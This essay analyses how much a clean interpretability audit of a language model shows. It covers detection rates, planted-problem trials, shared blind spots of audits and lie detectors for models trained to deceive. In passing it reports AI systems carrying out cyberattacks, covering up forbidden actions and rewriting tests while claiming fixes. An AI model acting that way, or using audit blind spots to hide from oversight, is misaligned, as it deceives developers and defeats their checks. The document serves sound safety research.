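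Anthropic has also measured how far the Jacobian lens agrees with an NLA. The NLA flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The researchers compared these with 594 unflagged positions, using a lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.853.

Agreement at this level suggests that both methods detect something real, but it also means they are far from independent. It doesn't show how often both miss the same problem, because nobody knew which of the unflagged positions involved awareness. The result also concerns suspicion of being tested, which may be easier to put into words than a hidden goal.

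On AuditBench, models that are hard for one method tend to be hard for others. Comparing weights helped little on models trained with example conversations, and most of the original tools also did poorly on them. These scores depend on both what a tool can detect and how an agent interprets it, so some of the shared failures may come from the agent.

All methods that read activations also depend on the audit's prompts. On the model that had learned to cheat at coding, the Jacobian lens found no sign of deception in prompts about other subjects. A probe, an NLA or an SAE would probably have had nothing to find there either.

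A developer can measure how much two methods' misses overlap by running both methods on the same set of planted models, with the same prompts, and counting the models that both miss. Separate detection rates for the two methods don't provide that number.

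## What a clean result does to the probability of a problem

Three numbers determine how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. The prior, p, is the probability before the audit that the model has a problem. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the audit flags a model with a problem. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it flags a model without one.

A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the model has a problem and the audit misses it, with probability p(1 − d), or the model has none and the audit raises no false alarm, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a problem after a clean audit is the first way's share of the total:

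P(problem | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 models, 100 of which have a problem, and the false positive rate f is 10%. The audit clears 810 of the 900 models without a problem. If the detection rate d is 50%, it also clears 50 models with a problem, which make up 5.8% of the 860 cleared models. If d is 90%, it clears only 10 models with a problem, and their share falls to 1.2%.

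The same rule is simpler in odds:

Odds after a clean audit = p/(1 − p) × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, doesn't depend on the prior, so developers who disagree about how likely the model is to have a problem can still agree on how much a clean audit should change the odds. With d at 90% and f at 10%, the ratio is one ninth. A clean audit then lowers a 50% probability of a problem to 10%, and a 1% probability to about 0.1%.

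Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this ratio to tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. At these same rates, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem about as much as 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark where a risky model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000. But if d and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and a clean result doesn't change the probability, even if the detection rate is 90%.

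Kaur also derives how strong the evidence must be to justify release. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a developer should release only when the odds of a problem are 1 to 100 or lower. With f at 10%, meeting that threshold requires a detection rate of about 92% if the prior is 10%, and about 99% if the prior is 50%.

### The limit set by a fixed vocabulary

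The detection rate is an average over all the problems a model might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that a share u of these possible problems lies outside the audit's feature vocabulary, and that the audit never finds those. If it finds the others at a rate v, then

d = (1 − u) × v

so d can't exceed 1 − u. The table gives the probability of a problem after a clean audit, with p and f both at 10%.

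| Share outside the vocabulary (u) | Audit finds 90% of the rest | Audit finds all of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 5.8% |

With u at 30%, the probability of a problem after a clean result stays above about 3.6% however many prompts or agents the developer adds. Extra runs can raise v but don't change u. They also make a false alarm more likely, which raises the limit slightly. Even with no false alarms, the probability couldn't fall below 3.2%.

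The 30% figure for u is invented, because nobody knows the real value. u depends on which problems could arise and whether the dictionary and its labels can express them, so it can't be estimated from explained variance. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance could have a u of 5% or 60%.

The audit's own findings don't reveal u either, although statisticians have ways to estimate what a search has yet to find. The Good–Turing method, often explained with animal species, does this by counting sightings of species seen exactly once. If 20 of 1,000 sightings are of such species, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 2%.

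Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt this idea to failures of AI systems. After every test session, their method updates an upper limit on the probability that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. They tried it on real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The limit fell below 10% after about 3,000 sessions on average.

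That version assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Li and colleagues also allow for an unreliable automatic labeller, but only if there is some chance that a more reliable source will correctly label each true failure. Otherwise the labeller could miss the same failures every time, and the method would give no valid limit. A feature search does not meet this condition for failures outside its list. If it found 40 kinds of problem and then nothing new in 10,000 transcripts, the developer could infer that few kinds detectable by the search remained, but u would be as uncertain as before.

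A developer could restore the condition by having people check a random sample of transcripts without looking at the labels. In the coding experiment, a version of this approach needed 896 reliable labels instead of about 3,000, but it required running almost three times as many sessions. Checking this way would help only with problems the checkers could recognise.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that researchers can correct an audit's findings for the failures it missed if they know the probability that it finds each hidden failure. If they don't know that probability, the audit gives them only an upper limit on how well aligned the system is.

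### Bounding the miss rate with planted problems

To measure d, a developer needs models that are known to have a problem, usually because it was planted deliberately. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and observes that laboratories routinely build them but almost never report how often their tests detect the problem. Without that rate, readers can't work out how much a clean result should lower their estimate of the probability of a problem.

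Suppose an audit misses a share m of problems. It then catches n in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect record:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true miss rate were above the bound, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n for large n. The last column of the table treats the bound as the true miss rate in Bayes' rule, again with p and f at 10%.

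| Planted problems, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Probability of a problem after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.1% |
| 56 | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The first row matches the test by Treutlein and colleagues, in which a human researcher working with an auditing agent caught all three saboteur models. An audit that misses well over half of such models could still catch three out of three. The researcher also cleared both harmless models, which by the same formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the false-alarm rate.

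AuditBench has 56 models, and no tool came close to catching the problems in all of them. If a tool did, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 5.2%. A single miss would raise that bound to 8.2%. To lower it to 1%, a developer would have to plant problems in 299 models, and the tool would have to catch every one.

The formula also requires independent trials. The 56 AuditBench models contain only 14 different behaviours. If an audit always did equally well on all four versions of a behaviour, there would be 14 independent trials, and a perfect record would give a bound of 19%. Repeated runs on the same model aren't independent either. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 896 times, and treating 896 successes as independent would give a bound of 0.3%, which is far too low. Kaur likewise counts a tester's hundred questions as one trial if each is based on the last answer.

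The developer must also choose n in advance. If it repaired the audit after each miss and stopped testing once it had a long run of successes, the bound would no longer hold. Even a valid bound isn't the probability that the miss rate is low, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for the same formula. The last column of the table is a cautious illustration rather than a 95% guarantee.

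### Whether real problems resemble planted ones

All these bounds assume that the trial cases resemble the real ones. Kaur points out that a model that never misbehaves on test prompts could still misbehave often in use, if the harm is concentrated in situations that the test hardly samples. Without an assumption linking test prompts to real use, the test sets no upper limit on harm in use. Trials on models with planted problems likewise need an assumption linking them to models with natural problems.

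Suppose that 60% of the problems that could arise in ordinary training resemble the planted ones, and that the audit catches 95% of those. The audit then detects between 57% and 97% of real problems, depending on how many of the other 40% it catches. If p and f are both 10%, the probability of a problem after a clean audit could be anywhere from 0.4% to 5%. Testing more planted models of the same kind would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the 60% is right or how many of the unfamiliar problems the audit catches.

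This makes resemblance the weakest step in the calculation. A developer can get a tighter bound by running more trials, and it can estimate f by auditing models it has good reason to think harmless. But checking resemblance would require a fair sample of real hidden problems, which nobody has. Even among planted problems, d varies. AuditBench's best tool did more than twice as well on models trained with documents as on those trained with conversations.

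Planted trials probably also include too few cases from outside the vocabulary, so they underestimate u and make the results look too good. Researchers can plant only problems they have thought of, and a problem that people can easily name is more likely to have a clear label in the dictionary.

### Two audits with the same blind spot

A developer might run a second audit to catch problems the first one misses. If each audit misses 30% of problems and their misses are independent, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

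Now suppose that 20 percentage points of each miss rate are a common blind spot, a set of problems that neither audit can ever find. Each audit's other 10 points come from the remaining 80% of problems, so it misses 12.5% of those. If these misses are independent, both audits miss

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 0.2125

or about 21%, more than twice as much as before.

If the probability of a problem is 10% before any audit and each audit has a 10% false-alarm rate, one clean audit lowers that probability to 3.6%. A second clean audit lowers it to 1.2% if all the errors are independent, but only to 2.8% if both audits have the common blind spot.

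Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, take this model from reliability engineering, which uses it for backup systems that fail for the same reason. If g is the size of the blind spot and q is each audit's miss rate outside it, then k audits all miss

g + (1 − g) × qᵏ

As k grows, the second term approaches zero and g remains. In the example, an unlimited number of audits with the same blind spot would still miss 20% of problems, while two fully independent audits would miss 9%. Feature searches that share a dictionary and labels have a blind spot of at least u.

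Using different tools reduces the overlap in what audits miss but may not remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared 27 versions of a program, each written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee theorized that this can happen even without shared code, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Some hidden problems may likewise be hard for every kind of audit to find.

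Language models that judge text share many errors too, which matters because most auditing agents are language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. These judges were not doing safety audits, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but a developer shouldn't treat agreement among several agents as several separate confirmations.

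### Testing deception detectors without confirmed cases

Measuring d is hardest for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They describe three reasons why apparent examples may not qualify.

One possibility is that the behaviour is a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise have learned to respond to the name without aiming to make Alice believe something false.

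Role-play can also make a model look dishonest. In one test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was safe, but it wrote the answer like a scene in a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. MASK's method would label this answer dishonest, although the model may have been treating the exchange as fiction.

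The instructions can also change what the model believes, and a model that repeats a false statement it sincerely believes isn't lying. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning, as if it believed this. With the MASK characters, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked.

Wrong labels can make a measured detection rate too low or too high. If a sincere mistake is labelled a lie, a detector that correctly ignores it is scored as missing a lie, and if fiction is labelled a lie, a detector that flags it is scored as catching one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda considered several ways around this problem, such as detecting any statement the model knows to be false, or training a known belief into the model. They found these useful but insufficient, because each still requires someone to establish what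 the model believes. They accept that a detector developed on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but object that nobody can yet test whether it does.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to supply better examples in *Did you lie?* by training 13 models to hold a belief and deny it. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons about this and uses the feminine forms, but when asked directly, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers kept only examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and they checked that models also acted on such beliefs in situations unlike their training. They also examined seven existing families of planted models, including AuditBench, and found limited evidence that most of these held the beliefs they were supposed to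 be lying about.

They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models that had been told to lie. The scores are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of d and 1 − f, measured here on single answers.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed honesty and deception | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
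| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

At a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, so a clean result doesn't change the probability of a problem. If an audit of whole models scored 0.65 with a false-alarm rate of 10%, its detection rate would be 40%, and a clean result would lower a prior of 10% only to 6.9%. A developer who had measured 0.81 on instructed lies, with the same false-alarm rate, would have expected a clean result to lower the same prior to 3.3%.

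A language model that read the written reasoning did much better on the trained lies, at 0.82. But the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning showed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. Cooney and colleagues describe the difficulty as circular, because to prove that a model is lying, researchers must find out what it really believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose, and real lies may be harder to detect.

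Labels are also a problem in research on automated detection of verbal deception. The meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that in about a quarter of reports, researchers had inferred which statements were deceptive from plausible or unreliable criteria. Reported accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher when researchers couldn't verify the truth than when they could.

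Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a certain goal". They consider a weaker use more plausible, in which a detector is one of several auditing tools and only has to help find bad behaviour. Researchers can test this use without establishing what the model believes.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda suggest some ways to get better evidence, such as having two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying and giving only one of them the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful, and nobody has to label any lies. The games would need to vary, since a detector could otherwise learn the rules of one game instead of how to recognise lies.

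They are also optimistic about studying agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict what it reports. A coding agent that rewrites a test and then claims to have fixed the program leaves a record that people can check. Such cases would let a developer estimate d from natural misconduct, though only from kinds that someone has already caught.

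## Whether absence can be shown, and whether it must be

A measured detection rate can make a hidden problem less probable, but it can't rule one out. Some researchers have hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could go further and show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. People sometimes call the argument for this enumerative safety, because it depends on a full list:

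1. A model can give testers whatever answers they want to see, but its internal processes are much harder to fake.
2. A complete decomposition of the model lists every mechanism it contains.
3. If no mechanism on the list is deceptive, the model contains no deceptive mechanism.

Anthropic researchers suggested in their 2022 work on superposition that listing all of a model's features could help give people confidence that it would never deliberately deceive them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. Developers currently learn that a jailbreak exists only when someone finds it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could look inside models. Blocking them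 all would also require knowing that none had been missed.

### Problems with the premises

Internal processes may well be harder to fake than answers, which is a reason to examine them, but that doesn't mean the tools for examining them will find every problem. A feature search can miss a problem even in a model that isn't faking anything.

An auditor needs a list of features that is both complete and understandable, and no existing list is known to be both. The 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3-8B activation describe it completely, but each number is hard to interpret on its own, so nobody would take the lack of a "deception" label among them as evidence of safety. SAE latents leave out part of the activation, and a list of neurons omits the attention layers.

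Even a complete and readable list might not be enough to rule out lying, because a lie can be a relation between entries that are harmless on their own. An auditor would have to check combinations too, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 4 × 10⁴⁴ possible groups of ten.

The argument would work if models always represented deception as a single feature and the auditor's list was sure to include it. Models do seem to have simple features for falsehood and concealment, so a search has some chance of finding deception. To prove absence, an auditor would need to show that deception cannot occur without one of these features.

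A formal proof could avoid the list. A model checker is a program for proving that a stated property holds across a whole system, including the parts that no person understands. If it succeeded on a language model, the property would hold for the actual network. Whether this is feasible for networks of useful size is an open question. Somebody would also have to define the property mathematically, which is much harder for "never deceives its users" than for "never outputs this string".

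### Nanda's case against high reliability

In May 2025, Nanda argued that without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor tests of a model's outputs will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He roughly defined high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thought supporters of interpretability were applying an uneven standard, because they rejected output tests for having serious flaws when interpretability has flaws that may be just as hard to fix.

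Some of Nanda's reasons concern the tools, which make errors, miss features and explain only part of a model's behaviour. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they have to judge their explanations by indirect measures. He expects this to remain a problem as the tools improve, because a better score on an indirect measure doesn't establish that an explanation is right.

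He also thinks that models contain some clean, understandable structure and a long tail of odd rules, special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but isn't sure. If he is right, an auditor could ignore much of what existing dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Otherwise, the most important part of the model may be the hardest to interpret.

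Proving a negative is the hardest part of an audit. An auditor who finds no mechanism for deception has to know that the search didn't miss one, and Nanda asks whether that would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. No percentage is enough by itself, since the mechanism could be in the part that isn't understood. Tests on planted problems can't easily provide that assurance either. To show with 95% confidence that an audit misses fewer than one problem in 1,000, a developer would have to plant nearly 3,000 independent problems, and the audit would have to catch them all.

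Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers intended. A simple calculation supports this view by showing that a flag can be strong evidence of a problem even when a clean result is very weak evidence of its absence. Suppose that a model has a 10% probability of having a problem before the audit, and that the audit flags 30% of models with a problem and 1% of those without one. A flag raises the probability to 77%, while a clean result lowers it only to 7.3%.

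Nanda isn't very confident in all this, because it is partly a forecast about research that nobody has done yet. He also sets a high bar, and an audit that falls far short of 99.9% could still be worth running. He wants to keep interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. Behavioural tests, monitoring of a model's written reasoning and interpretability can each catch some problems that the others miss, if their errors differ enough.

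### Running only the part that people understand

One reader of Nanda's essay proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build and run a version made only of the understood parts. A deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1% could do no harm, because it would no longer be running. Researchers would only have to test whether the rebuilt model was still useful, which is much easier than working out what the remainder contained. The rebuilt model might be good enough to automate research, or to serve as a trusted overseer while people worked to understand the rest.

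Another reader agreed in principle but objected that current explanations are nowhere near 99.9%. The best ones account for about 20–50% of the behaviour of the tiny parts of a model they describe. These figures come from causal scrubbing, which tests how well a model would perform if it could use only the input patterns included in the explanation. Researchers had applied it to explanations of how models continue repeated sequences and how a small network checks whether brackets match. One of them later said they were unsure what the percentages meant. A score of 50% could mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but missing many minor details.

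Another reply questioned whether the "understood" parts are understood. An SAE's reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't cover, such as in the exact values of the latents. Suppose a latent is labeled "formal tone" and a later layer distinguishes 16 levels of its activity. The latent can then carry up to four bits of information, but an auditor who notes only whether it fires gets at most one. The rest remains in the rebuilt model, and the auditor can't tell from the label what it is for. The latent may also mean something slightly different from its label, and many parts that make sense individually may do something unexpected together.

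The proposal still improves on the enumeration argument in one way, because it tests the known part instead of making a claim about the unknown part. It would remove any harmful computation that exists only in the reconstruction error, but not a problem that the reconstruction preserves under a misleading label or one that arises from a combination of latents. The person who raised the objection about hidden information thought it partly pedantic and worried more about whether anyone could reach 99.9% in practice.

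### What automated researchers might change

Nanda makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do interpretability research. He finds it hard to predict what the equivalent of thousands of years of expert work in a data centre could achieve, and he thinks this could well happen before superintelligence. The systems might discover new methods or inspect every SAE latent in detail. Another reader of the essay suggested that they might understand a model well enough to build a new one from the parts they had interpreted.

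Inspecting every latent is a small task by these standards. If an AI system spent one minute on each of 131,072 latents, it would finish in about 91 days, and 1,000 copies would need a little over two hours. This could correct many bad labels, but it would not add missing latents to the dictionary, and checking combinations would take far longer. The developer would also have to trust the AI systems doing the inspection. Nanda would have such systems supervise and control other AI systems before assigning them to interpretability.

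### Uses that do not require proof of absence

Sam Marks, who debated with Nanda whether probing experiments are a fair test of SAEs, thinks that even approximate interpretability is already useful. He looked for a project that needed only a little insight into a model's mechanism. One idea became SHIFT, a technique in which researchers use a vague understanding of a classifier to guess which of its components respond to a misleading cue, then rely on the rest as a better classifier.

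A classifier trained to recognise nurses might partly rely on whether a biography describes a woman. A researcher could look for components that respond to gender, switch them off and measure whether the classifier improves on biographies of male nurses. This doesn't require a complete list of components. If the researcher misses one, the classifier improves less, so the researcher can judge how well the method worked from the size of the improvement.

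Marks also thinks most of the value of interpretability does not depend on finding things nobody anticipated. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at discovering unknown concepts. Both views can be true of the same tool, but a developer can measure an audit's detection rate only for problems someone has anticipated.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda compared the field to biology, whose subject may also be too complex ever to understand fully. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, proposed a modest goal in his summary. He said that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by if they have other techniques to fill the gaps. A tool that met this goal would still miss a given concept about 19% of the time. That could be acceptable for a monitor that has many chances to detect a problem, but it is a poor basis for concluding that no problem exists.

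Another reader of Nanda's essay argued that developers only need to know the trend across a series of models. If each generation helps to align the next, signs of deception should be few and falling, whereas a model pretending to be aligned should produce many, and more over time. Tracking the trend would avoid the need for a complete list of features, but a falling count is reassuring only if the detection rate stays the same. If a new model represents deception differently and the old dictionary responds to it less, the count will fall even if the model is just as deceptive.

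AI control is an attempt to limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. A control researcher who commented on the essay largely agreed with Nanda and doubted that internal evidence would convince other people that a model was deceptive. The researcher added that interpretability doesn't obviously help a developer who already knows that a model is scheming and wants to use it safely. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a response to Nanda's list of 20 ways the field might help, had already made the stronger argument that people can probably achieve most of these aims better without interpretability, especially preventing deception.

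### How the laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve problems that are directly relevant to making advanced AI go well and where it has an advantage. It measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. It also does work that doesn't involve a model's internals.

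Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that researchers can easily fool themselves and that an objective task helps them find out whether an insight is true. He did not want to give up curiosity-driven research, which he thinks can be very powerful. Self-deception is a strong concern for clean audits, because an auditor who finds nothing in a new model gets no feedback on whether the result was right.

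*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this approach makes interpretability methods compete with methods that read only a model's outputs and need fewer resources, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains little. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a method that fails, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the explanation may be invented.

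The criticism is a fair warning about what researchers will stop studying. If a full understanding of models is possible, short-term tasks may not lead to it. But a method that hasn't produced a full understanding can't support a claim of absence either, and tests with known answers at least show how often it fails.

Anthropic's interpretability team held on longer to its long-term aim of fully understanding models. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

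One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out what its models were thinking when they did such things.

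An investigation of this kind has an important advantage over an audit because the investigators know that something happened and when. They can look for possible causes and test them by changing the situation. If they find nothing, they know they have missed something, whereas a developer doesn't know after a clean audit whether there was anything to find.

Cammarata's claim that most neurons are already readable has revived hopes of understanding whole networks. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

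### What developers claim from clean audits

A clean audit can lead a developer to make any of three claims, which this table lists from the one that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most.

| Claim | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| The audit found no problem | What it searched, and with which tools |
| The audit would probably have found a problem of a tested kind | How often it detects that kind of problem, and whether planted cases resemble real ones |
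| The model has no problem | That the audit would have caught every kind of problem the model could have |

Anthropic's published documents contain careful examples of the weakest claim. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for various internal states. One was evaluation awareness, which here means treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a substantive choice. A score of 1 means the state is "absent from the readouts", which is a claim about what the tools found, not about whether the state was absent from the model. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or unconnected to anything the model does, and higher scores mean the readouts connect the state to a particular choice.

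By this measure, evaluation awareness influenced Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The tools may have missed it in some of the other 57% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. As cheema objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card also gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model behave better, the audit's other results look too good, and a reader can't tell by how much.

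Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes beyond reporting what an audit found. It covers models including Claude Mythos 5 and concludes that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this conclusion:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
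- The particular training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, Anthropic's audit of the models' values and behaviour, makes its presence unlikely.

This is a probabilistic version of the strongest claim in the table. The audit is only one of the four arguments, and it supports a weaker conclusion alone than all four do together. Combining them is reasonable if their errors are fairly independent, but the argument from experience may not be independent of the audit. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed a problem in them, and if Anthropic audited them with similar tools, the same blind spot could affect both arguments.

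Anthropic argues that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low, not that such misalignment is unlikely. The distinction is sensible because an audit may never trigger the problem. The report's limitations include the possibilities that such misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

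The rest of the argument concerns safeguards that should work even if the audit missed something, such as monitoring, sandboxing (running a model where it can't affect other systems) and code review. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that these would prevent a catastrophe caused by unknown pervasive misalignment. In simplified form,

P(catastrophe) = P(problem) × P(problem leads to catastrophe despite the safeguards)

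Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance of a problem, and that a problem would lead to a catastrophe 30% of the time despite the safeguards. The risk is then 0.6%. To reduce it to 0.1%, the developer could improve the audit until the chance of a problem was about 0.3%, or improve the safeguards until they let through only 5% of cases. The developer would not have to prove that the model has no problem, but would need good evidence for both numbers.

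Anthropic revised such a judgement in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, raising its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The earlier assessment was therefore somewhat too confident by Anthropic's own later standard.

### Whether laws ask for more than audits can show

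Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments have begun to expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They base this on a review of 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. Yet outside evaluators mostly have access only to what a model writes and does. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against their original text, so their account of individual laws may contain errors.

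A safety claim is fragile if independent evaluators can't reproduce the evidence for it, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. A fragile claim can still be true. Behavioural tests are adequate for many purposes, such as showing that a model has a certain ability or measuring its bias. But they can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that doesn't reveal its objective during the test produces the same test results as a model without one.

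The same reasoning applies to a feature search whose dictionary has no latent for the objective. Outsiders also can't repeat the search when developers keep their dictionaries private. Both problems make a claim of absence fragile when it rests on a search that found nothing. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is too immature to fill the gap alone. They think the strongest objection to their own proposal is that it could replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile internal evidence.

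Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which evaluators reproduce three kinds of internal evidence on secure hardware. A probe has to detect the relevant property with an AUROC of at least 0.95, switching off certain components has to change the behaviour by a set amount, and a comparison has to show that the mechanism appeared during safety training. If all three agree, an error in any one method is less likely to explain the result. They think evaluators could already do the first two tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest models.

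The trial would test claims that a model reliably does something in a specified context, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. The evaluator must be able to check the behaviour on examples the developer hasn't seen. "The model has no hidden objective" doesn't fit this form, so even a successful trial wouldn't verify that claim, which motivated the proposal. Like trials with planted problems, it could support only a narrower claim about a tested behaviour. If evaluators can't reproduce the evidence reliably, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to prove, instead of accepting weaker evidence for the same claims.
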